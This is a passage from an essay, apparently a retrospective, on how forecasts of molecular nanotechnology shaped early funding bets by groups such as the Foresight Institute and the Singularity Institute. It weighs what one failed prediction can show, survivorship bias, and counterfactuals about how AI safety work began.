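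This is good advice for a government that wants useful products, but it applies less well to preventing disasters, where one neglected danger can outweigh many successes elsewhere. The essay also expresses doubt that AI companies could change course so smoothly, because their investors are paying for the original vision itself.

The Foresight Institute, the main charity for molecular nanotechnology, once had to wait for assemblers. It now judges even work on molecular machines partly by what the researchers can achieve before human-level AI arrives. This may well be the right test, given how fast AI has improved, but it again ties part of the institute's budget to the arrival of a single technology. If the institute is wrong about when that will happen, the grants for nanotechnology, its original subject, are the most exposed.

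### How much weight one case can bear

Nobody can tell from this record how wrong the planners were. Suppose that in 2000 the true chance of assemblers by 2020 was equally likely to be 95%, 20% or 2%. After the miss, the probability of the 95% figure falls to about 3%, but the 2% figure is only slightly more likely than the 20% figure, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen either. We therefore can't tell whether the believers wasted a quarter of their effort or most of it. Cotton-Barratt warns that a danger that fails to appear tends to look, in hindsight, as if it never had any chance of happening.

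The sums were also tiny. Notes from GiveWell's (2011) conversation with the Singularity Institute list four full-time salaries totalling about $226,000 a year and a visiting fellows programme at about $15,000 a month. Together these come to roughly $406,000 a year, a quarter of which is about $100,000. Wasting that much hardly matters financially, and a group with three or four employees can't diversify much even if theory recommends it. Lessons about splitting a budget apply better to a funder with hundreds of millions of dollars than to the people in this case.

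People remember the nanotechnology scare because some of those involved later became important in AI. Groups that bet on a date, lost and disbanded are less likely to be remembered, so the reusable share of the work probably looks larger here than it usually is. A correct date would distort the picture in the opposite direction, because the preparations would now look like ordinary prudence and nobody would study them as a bet.

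The largest gap is that no one knows what would have happened without the nanotechnology deadline. Yudkowsky might have started the institute anyway, since at seventeen he had already put intelligence ahead of material plenty. He might have started it five years later and built it more carefully, or taken a job as a programmer. It is also unclear how much an institute founded to build a superhuman AI encouraged other people to try. Any such encouragement would count against the credit the false deadline gets for starting AI safety early, and no one has a way to measure either.
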